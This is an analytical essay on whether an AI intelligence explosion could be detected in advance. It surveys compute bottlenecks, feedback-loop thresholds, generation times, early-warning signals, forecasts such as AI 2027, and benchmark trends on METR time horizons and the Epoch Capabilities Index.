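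The answer depends on how easily labour can make up for a lack of computing power. Researchers might choose their experiments more carefully, or use small tests to learn what will work in large models. But an idea may have to be tried at nearly full scale before anyone knows whether it works. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing power got cheaper relative to researchers' wages. They had 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

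They estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. An elasticity above 1 means labour can readily replace computing power, while one below 1 means a shortage of computing power eventually holds back research however much labour there is. The estimate was 2.58 when they used the raw amount of computing power, and −0.10 when they used the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments must get larger as the models do.

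The second result is especially shaky because the pair had no separate figures for research computing. They assumed that every company, in every year, used a third as much computing power for research as for training, which amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. A later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 found that experiments used about nine times as much computing power as final training runs. The size of the ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but no one has shown that it did.

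Even a real bottleneck might allow software progress to become far too fast for governments to follow. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson uses a formula in which computing power limits research, and supposes that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs starts work today. With one plausible setting, software progress becomes at most about 30 times as fast. A year of progress would then take about 12 days, which is an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition.

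Experiments could narrow the range. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning research teams different computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be informed guesses, but could begin to show which of Whitfill and Wu's results is closer to the truth.

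### Crossing the threshold before full automation

Acceleration is self-sustaining when progress keeps speeding up with the same number of people and chips. This requires each improvement in AI to raise research output enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one, which can happen even if AI does not do all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close AI is to this threshold.

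They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Historically, each doubling of software efficiency has added about 4.5 points. They assume r is 1, so software efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If a 4.5-point gain doubles research effort, the next doubling of efficiency takes as long as the last one, and if it more than doubles research effort, progress speeds up. The threshold is therefore about 15% more research effort per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to reach the threshold it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

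The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead of the model that Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. If Anthropic's staff were right that AI had since made them four times as productive, their productivity rose by an average of about 9% per point. That is about 0.56 on the scale where 1 is the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true value may be even lower.

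This margin may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, it would be about 19% per point, and we would already have crossed the threshold. The margin also depends on an estimate that software efficiency triples every year. They cite another estimate of tenfold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9%, if everything else stayed the same. But research effort has probably grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Outsiders cannot settle the matter without a breakdown of the companies' research budgets.

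A measured acceleration could also be a false alarm. AI might rapidly improve one part of training while another stays the same, and progress would stall once the unchanged part used most of the computing power. Or the part that AI is improving might have little room left for improvement. Code that already gets half of what a chip can deliver can be made at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also think AI progress could accelerate on tasks with a clear score, such as making algorithms more efficient, while AI's broader abilities improve no faster.

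Several weak feedback loops can together cross a threshold that none of them would cross alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field help research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of these loops outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth, on paper, within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation of the other tasks advances fast enough.

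Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* roughly estimates that the software loop has about a 50% chance of sustaining an acceleration by itself, better chip technology about 65%, and producing more chips about 80%. So the loops most likely to sustain an acceleration are also the easiest to see, because a company cannot build chip factories secretly or quickly.

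The same addition applies across companies. Suppose three companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains 0.2 from each of the other two through published papers, shared tools and people who change jobs. Each company alone is well below the threshold, but by Burtsev's method the number for the group is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1. Inspecting each company separately would therefore not show that the group had crossed the threshold.

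### The time between generations

All these equations treat progress as continuous, but AI companies improve their systems in steps. Ord calls the time one pass through the feedback loop takes the *generation time*, a term he borrows from the study of population growth, disease and nuclear chain reactions. It might be seconds for an AI that rewrites the software tools around it, months for a new training run, and decades for a new method of making chips.

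In the continuous model, the curve rises to infinity at a definite date if the exponent on A, 1 + λ − β, is above 1. This exponent is above 1 exactly when r is. With Chan and colleagues' figures, the exponent is 1.39, which is almost the same as r only because β happens to be close to 1.

Ord shows that progress can't become infinite by any date if the loop takes a fixed amount of time. Only a finite number of generations fit before that date, and each adds a finite improvement, however large. Reaching infinity requires generations to shorten quickly enough that their total length is finite. In an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, for example, successive doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, six months and so on, for a total of four years. Ord doubts that generations can keep getting shorter like that. He expects growth to accelerate while machines replace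 people and the loop gets shorter, then become very fast but steady exponential growth, and finally plateau.

Fermi's pile shows how much the generation time affects how long people have to react. When uranium atoms split in a chain reaction, under 1% of the neutrons emerge seconds later, and the rest emerge almost at once. At k = 1.0006, the reaction couldn't grow without the late neutrons, so it took two minutes to double and the team had time to shut it down. If the team had raised k by about another 1%, the neutrons released almost at once would have sustained the reaction on their own, and it would have doubled in a fraction of a second.

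Longer gaps between AI models give people more time but fewer measurements of progress. Suppose a company's AI workforce improves only when a new model arrives, once every three months, and the other figures match the 17-month example. Progress then takes a little over two years to become ten times as fast, and an outsider gets nine measurements in that time. The first four models improve on their predecessors by factors of about 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.6, which the outsider could easily mistake for steady progress. The eighth and ninth improve by factors of about 2.7 and 3.5. Ord points out that larger jumps between models also reduce the chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate power.

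Ord also shows that no set of measurements over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes next. Suppose an index of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten points a month, the index will never reach infinity, even though in the standard continuous model a growth rate that keeps rising means the index will do so on a definite date. Weak returns now could also give way to strong ones later. Ord still counts strong returns as evidence for an explosion, and recommends looking at how the returns are changing and how far the generation time could fall. He suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times. Companies must already know how long their training runs take, so generation time would be much easier to measure than r.

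An acceleration can be dangerous without being explosive in Ord's sense. If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, society would still face a decade of progress every year.

### Signs of slowing down before a shift

Scientists who study lakes, climates and financial markets have looked for warning signs they can use without knowing the equations that govern a system. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Marten Scheffer and colleagues describe how many systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. For example, a lake about to turn from clear to murky takes longer to clear after each storm.

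In a simple model, a fraction α of any disturbance remains after one month, and a new random disturbance arrives every month. The variance of the readings, which measures the size of their fluctuations, is 1/(1 − α²) times the variance of the monthly disturbances. This ratio is 1.3 when α is 0.5, 5.3 when α is 0.9, and 50 when α is 0.99. As α rises, each reading also resembles the previous one more closely. An observer can therefore look for fluctuations that grow larger and last longer, without needing a theory of how lakes work.

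Fermi's pile behaved this way, with the count taking longer to settle after each change as k approached 1. If Burtsev's model is right, AI research would too, because the effect of a small gain or loss would fade more slowly as R approached 1. A company could test this by withdrawing AI assistance from some teams for a month and measuring how long its later systems were worse as a result. If the effect lasted longer each time the company repeated the test, R would be approaching the threshold.

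But the method needs many readings during a slow approach to the threshold. Fermi's team added one layer at a time, and each changed k only a little. AI companies release only a few major models a year. If Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 0.56 is right, a single model that doubled the gain in research effort per point would push the industry past the threshold between one reading and the next. Slowing down is also a poor guide to how large the shift will be, because it occurs before mild shifts as well as drastic ones.

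Some shifts give no such sign. Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham demonstrated this with models of animal populations in *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning* (2010). A system should slow down before a shift if it behaves like a ball in a smooth valley that gradually becomes shallower, because the ball takes longer to roll back to the bottom. But some populations never settle down, and rise and fall chaotically even in a constant environment. Hastings and Wysham found that random events can tip such a population into a completely different pattern without its fluctuations changing beforehand. They concluded that some real ecosystems probably behave this way too.

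Which of these cases AI research resembles may depend on how an explosion starts. If companies hand over their research to AI one task at a time, the valley gets shallower gradually, and someone testing for that might notice. If it starts with a new learning algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects, the discovery would replace the valley with a different one, and even perfect measurements of the old methods would show nothing unusual the day before the discovery.

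## Whether the order and dates of the steps can be predicted

Nobody can measure how close AI research is to a threshold, but that would matter less if forecasters could list the steps that come before an explosion. Several have written such lists since 2020, some with dates, and some of the entries can now be checked. A forecaster can be right that a step will come but wrong about its date, which leaves people with more or less time than they expected. Getting the order wrong could be worse, because people might wait for a step that comes only after the explosion. A step can also happen on schedule without leading to anything.

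### Canaries for superintelligence

In *How to Know If Artificial Intelligence Is About to Destroy Civilization* (2020), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", named after the birds miners used to detect poisonous gas. His canaries included AI that formulates its own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, and AI doctors. He thought that after one of these appeared, there would still be ample time to design off-switches before human-level AI arrived. He rejected the Turing test as a canary, because an AI that could pass for a human in conversation would already be at human level. He also rejected victories at games, because people had done most of the work of turning each game into a problem a machine could learn.

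Of the three warning signs, driverless taxis came first. In October 2020, eight months after Etzioni's essay, Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, and it has since expanded to other American cities. Its cars still drive only in areas the company has approved, so a strict reader could say that even this sign has not fully appeared. The other two have appeared only in part. AI systems can diagnose many written cases well, but doctors still look after patients. AI agents set up and run machine learning experiments, but OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

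No government or AI company appears to have treated driverless taxis as a warning about superintelligence. Regulators handled them as a road safety issue, which seems reasonable in hindsight. The taxis depend on sensors, maps and software made for driving, and these contributed little to the language models that now do AI research. Etzioni correctly picked something AI would learn to do, but it wasn't a step towards automating research.

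In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a more systematic way to choose canaries. Their method starts with a future event, such as AI outperforming people at most work. Experts list the abilities AI would need first, then draw an arrow from each to any others it would make easier. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, because progress on it should bring progress on the others. One candidate was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and retrieve it when it is useful in a new situation.

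This method would probably exclude driverless taxis, but it is much harder to tell when AI has flexible memory. Today's agents can take notes and search them later, but the model itself usually learns nothing permanent from its work. Experts could argue for years about whether such notes count as flexible memory. The arrows also reflect only what experts believed around 2020, before language models showed how many different abilities the same training could produce.

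### From 20% to 100% of tasks

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's mental work to being able to do all of it, but it doesn't name the steps in between.

The model uses effective computing power, which grows when companies spend more on chips, when chips improve, and when better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI that can do all tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training one that can do 20% of tasks. If effective computing power grew tenfold a year, that increase would take four years. But AI that does part of the research speeds up the growth, so his median estimate was about three years. He gave roughly a one in four chance that it would take less than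 a year.

When the climb begins depends on a separate assumption about how much training the most capable AI needs. Davidson could therefore be right that the climb takes three years but wrong by decades about when it starts.

It is also hard to tell whether the steps have started. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did 15.8% of a set of freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out. Anthropic's August figure for R&D work done with only high-level supervision was 26%. These figures fall on either side of 20%, and neither measures the share of the whole economy's mental work that Davidson had in mind.

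### The rungs of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives each step a name, a date and a research speed-up. The first step is the superhuman coder, which the project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defines as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The supporting forecast estimated how long humans alone would take to get from each step to the next, and how much AI would speed up the research.

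| Rung | Date in the scenario | Speed of AI research compared with humans alone | Time humans alone would need from the previous rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 times | – |
| Superhuman AI researcher (matches the best researchers at everything they do, but faster and cheaper) | August 2027 | 25 times | 4 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (far better than any human at AI research) | November 2027 | 250 times | 19 years |
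| Superintelligence (far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task) | December 2027 | 2,000 times | 95 years |

Four years of human research would take nearly ten months at 5 times the speed, and about two months at 25 times. Because the speed rises along the way, this step takes five months in the scenario. By the same reasoning, the last step fits 95 years of research into a month or two. If every speed-up were half as large, getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence would take 18 months instead of nine.

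The order of the steps follows largely from their definitions. An AI that matches the best researchers at everything they do must be able to code, and one that is better than people at nearly everything must be better at AI research. Seeing the steps happen in this order would therefore be poor evidence for the theory. Its substantive predictions are the dates of the steps and the time between them.

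Those dates were earlier than most of the authors expected. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, even Kokotajlo's median was later, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case.

### How the forecasts have held up

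The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concluded that the quantities predicted in the AI 2027 scenario were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on a test of fixing bugs in real software by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The race between the top American companies was also closer than predicted, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine.

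The overall grade depends on how the group averages its predictions. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. The result for time horizons depends even more on which curve is used, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but 104% of the pace on a corrected curve from the group's model.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated the overall pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's. The scenario's least accurate prediction was how much the public would care about AI, as measured by one survey. The group also saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects into a national effort, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026.

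Forecasts of when the rungs will be reached have moved much more than these grades suggest. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the original model, largely because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. It replaced the superhuman coder with an automated coder, an AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. Its authors then revised their dates through 2026:

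| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In less than a year, Lifland went from expecting an automated coder in 2032 to expecting a more advanced system in 2027. Governments that had planned around 2032 would have had about five fewer years to prepare.

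Some of the changes came from new data and some from new judgements. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both forecasters concluded in April that time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year, down from three.

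A simple forecast from August shows how much depends on such choices. It assumes that coding uplift minus one grows exponentially (an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference). Kokotajlo estimated that coding uplift was then 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would require an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If uplift was already 4, as Anthropic's poll suggested, it would arrive in September 2027. The disagreement over the poll therefore shifts the forecast by about eight months.

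In August, the group was somewhat reassured that extrapolating time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates. But the same people chose the estimates for all three, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which would be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. They now also put the chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

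In August, the effect of AI on research had been one of the areas where reality lagged furthest behind the scenario. Such a quick reversal could mean that progress suddenly accelerated or that nobody had been measuring it well. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. At 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2, which would leave little of the reversal to explain.

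In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks forecasters should have updated months earlier on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from company data. He argues that the length of real tasks AI could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* projected. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks with clear-cut answers.

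The AI Futures Project also assumes in its dates that nobody will deliberately slow AI down. If companies or governments do, a missed date won't show that the forecast was wrong.

Other forecasters have also had trouble with dates. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer in one year, to 2047. The median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years closer, to 2116. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the field has few resolved forecasts for judging anyone's accuracy.

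Forecasts one year ahead have a longer record. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions and found 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. That is respectable for specific claims about a fast-moving field, but not accurate enough for an alarm.

### A company that sets its own target

OpenAI's dated milestones are unusual because the company controls much of what determines whether it meets them. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) traces them to October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028.

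On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal, the intern. OpenAI defined the intern as AI that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher days. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) had described the intern in much the same terms in March, so OpenAI didn't invent the definition after the fact.

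The definition is still loose, because it doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. OpenAI's agents still needed someone to step in on more than half of the longer tasks they completed. A human intern who needed that much help might still be useful, so the claim can be true, but outsiders would learn little from it about how close OpenAI is to automating research.

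A company also has more control over its dates than a forecaster does. It can put more staff and computing power into a goal that is falling behind, and it decides when the system is good enough. Meeting the deadline is good evidence that OpenAI can plan a year ahead, but weaker evidence that AI progress follows a predictable schedule. OpenAI could also meet its 2028 goal without having the superhuman AI researcher of *AI 2027*, because it describes its automated researcher as working under human supervision.

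### What AI researchers expect to see

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers which milestones they would look for. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

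Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described roughly the same sequence, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then works more independently, and eventually makes scientific discoveries. Their agreement is weaker evidence than 17 independent forecasts would be. The script had the interviewers mention *AI 2027* before asking about milestones, and people who had thought a lot about the subject may have been more likely to accept the invitation.

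Coding ability was the most common type of milestone, mentioned eight times. A professor in China suggested an AI writing 10,000 lines of code without a mistake, enough to rewrite much of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Five people mentioned a single demonstration, such as an AI training a small language model with very little help. Others would look at researchers' productivity, and one suggested a tenfold increase. One would watch for models whose reasoning people could no longer follow. A forecasting researcher thought a fast takeoff would be more likely if companies kept their most advanced systems to themselves.

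Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers see the newest systems first, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to take those jobs. Some participants also thought that companies exaggerate to please investors. The academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talking about an intelligence explosion can damage a researcher's reputation.

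Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. That order is already less clear, because AI now does well on part of the supposedly harder skill while people still step in on many routine tasks. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (October 2026) reported on a test of "research taste", the judgement involved in designing experiments and interpreting results. Claude Opus 5.5 beat a baseline set by 24 human experts on eight tasks, at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt. The test leaves out choosing which problem to work on, so AI may still lack that part of the skill.

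Several participants were wary of tying policy to any particular milestone. One told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk it is meant to capture. Sarma and colleagues suggest a less concrete trigger: people with long timelines should reconsider them if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Whether that has happened depends on how the work is counted. OpenAI, counting working hours, reported that agents were already doing about three quarters of the work in August, while Anthropic, counting work done with little supervision, put the figure at about a quarter.

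### The Riemann hypothesis before office work

In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproved since 1859. In the same month, none of the six models in Epoch AI's test of real work met its standard for an employee. Anyone who had ranked these achievements by how hard they are for people would have expected models to meet the employee standard first.

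There are many smaller examples. OpenAI's model performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude did not finish Pokémon Red, a video game for children, until May 2026, and took about 112,000 steps to do it. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, an employee guessed that by mid-2028 AI would have only a 50% chance of moving an article from Google Docs onto two websites without help. The AI he tried had trouble with the footnotes.

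One likely reason is that mathematics offers clear feedback. A proof is either valid or it isn't, so companies can train a model on huge numbers of problems and reward it for correct answers. Nobody can score office work as clearly, and much of it depends on details that are obvious to the people who work there. AI also has failings that people don't, so a system that can help prove a famous conjecture may lack an ability that every human employee has.

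These results don't refute the sequence of steps in *AI 2027*, because those steps concern AI research and nobody has yet announced a system that reaches even the first. They do count against using ordinary competence as a signal. Some problems in AI research have clear scores, such as making code run faster, while others are more like office work. If progress on the scorable problems is enough to speed up AI research, an intelligence explosion could begin while AI still makes mistakes in footnotes. But AI could also keep solving famous problems for years without an intelligence explosion, if the other work is essential.

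One participant in Field and colleagues' study suggested tracking how uneven an AI's abilities are. An AI improving itself might get stuck wherever it is weak, so rapid acceleration would become more likely as its abilities evened out. This approach avoids guessing which ability comes next, but someone still has to decide which weaknesses matter for research.

Even a correct list of steps would not show what happens after the last one. Field and colleagues found that participants' predictions were similar up to the point where AI systems become autonomous developers, then diverged. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) treated this as a separate question. It asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) to suppose that AI had matched top researchers on various research tasks by 2027, and then to estimate the chance that progress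 would more than triple in speed. In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected about one year between full coding automation and superintelligence, while his close colleague Lifland expected about two.

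## Whether public measurements show AI progress accelerating

People outside AI companies have two main charts for judging whether AI progress is speeding up, which track time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both trends steepened in 2024, and the trend in Anthropic's version of the ECI steepened again in 2026. The meaning of these changes depends on how the scales work.

To measure time horizons, METR pays skilled professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR joined several sets of tasks so that very weak and very strong models would fit on one scale. The easiest set has 66 single-step tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, while the longest task takes about 30 hours, according to Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months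 the start of an AI acceleration?* An AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and α measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about one hour, according to Todd. A curve through those two points gives it a 68% chance of success on a three-hour task. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon describes how hard a task is for people, and the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would.

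METR's chart usually has a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means the horizon doubles at regular intervals. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and METR got the same figure after enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026. Anthropic put the more recent doubling time at about four months, which would mean the horizon grows about eightfold a year rather than about 3.3-fold.

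The ECI combines dozens of benchmarks using a similar curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch AI estimates all of these together, so it can compare two models that never took the same test. If a is 1, a model that scores 50% would score 73% with one more unit of ability, 88% with two, and 95% with three. Epoch AI then rescales ability so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

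A straight line on the ECI means a gain of the same number of points every year. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so steady progress on the ECI matches steady doubling on METR's chart. If either line becomes steeper and then stays straight, progress has sped up to a new steady pace. A feedback loop strong enough for an explosion would make the line keep getting steeper, so a single bend is only weak evidence of such a loop.

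### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. Time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024, enough to shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up. It took four measures of AI ability and fitted eight curves to each, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the test. This method penalises curves that bend only to match chance variation in the earlier data.

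The ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described the data best overall, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But on each measure, several other upward-bending curves also described the data well, so the data could not show whether progress sped up once or kept accelerating.

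The fourth measure, based on the coding test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code without outside tools, and companies have not focused on training for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The other three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

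### Three causes and one feedback loop

Reasoning models are enough to explain the acceleration in 2024. AI can't have done much of the research behind them, because Claude was still writing only a few percent of Anthropic's new code in February 2025.

A discovery like this makes AI more capable, but people still have to make the next one. A larger training run also makes AI more capable, but the next run must be larger still, and a company can't keep increasing its spending on chips faster than chipmakers can increase supply. Of the three causes, only AI doing the research starts the feedback loop, because each improvement in AI then speeds up the search for the next.

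Different causes of faster AI progress should affect the trend line differently. After one unusually large model, the line should return to its old slope at a higher level. A new training method might keep the line steep until researchers have used up its easy gains. If AI is speeding up research, the slope should keep rising as better models come into use, even if computing power grows no faster than before. In practice the causes overlap, because a company can start a larger training run in the same month that its researchers get a better AI assistant.

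### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, which includes internal tests. Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026, scored far above the earlier trend. Anthropic's estimate of how much the slope had risen depended on where it placed the break. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rose 1.86-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With a break at Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it rose 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4. The later break spreads the jump over two months instead of four and a half, and Mythos Preview is almost the only model after it.

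The distance from the old trend is a more stable measure. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend line, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend.

Todd wrote in May that this might be the start of an acceleration. Anthropic's index probably gives more weight than Epoch AI's to coding and to long tasks done without help, the skills that matter most for automating AI research. Models might also have begun to learn general skills such as planning and correcting their own mistakes. If so, an AI that can keep a project on course for several weeks might need to improve only a little to do so for several months. One of Todd's readers objected that junior programmers who can handle several weeks' work aren't necessarily ready to direct a project that takes years.

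But Todd thought the jump was more likely to reflect a fluke, catching up or a larger training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests that it was about five times as large. He also doubted that AI assistance had been strong enough to explain the jump. Greenblatt estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress only about 1.2 times, whereas the jump looked like six months of progress in two. Anthropic credited its human researchers. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later, was only one point above the old trend line. That fits a jump caused by a single large model, although Mythos Preview had had little time to help with Opus 4.7.

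Gary Marcus wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos Preview was close to the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This wasn't an independent test, because Naam had converted Anthropic's own scores to Epoch AI's scale. The same scores look like a jump when compared with Anthropic's earlier models, but like ordinary progress when compared with the best models from all companies, because Anthropic had been behind.

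Todd had said in advance that if Mythos Preview was as far ahead as Anthropic's index implied, its 80% time horizon should be about six hours. Naam reads the figure on METR's chart as about four hours. By his rule of thumb, the shortfall corresponds to about three ECI points, or half of the model's lead over the old trend.

### Releases since April

METR's November investigation of Anthropic provides the best evidence on whether the faster pace lasted. METR found that models had improved 1.9 times as fast on Anthropic's index since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* As Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the unreleased models rule out a single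 step at Mythos Preview with no other change, which the public models alone could not do.

METR was also confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI but thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

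The public ECI does not show a similar change for the industry as a whole. The following table combines Epoch AI's older scores with the 166 that Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*:

| Best model at the time | Date | ECI | Points per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 | 22 |
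| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 14 |

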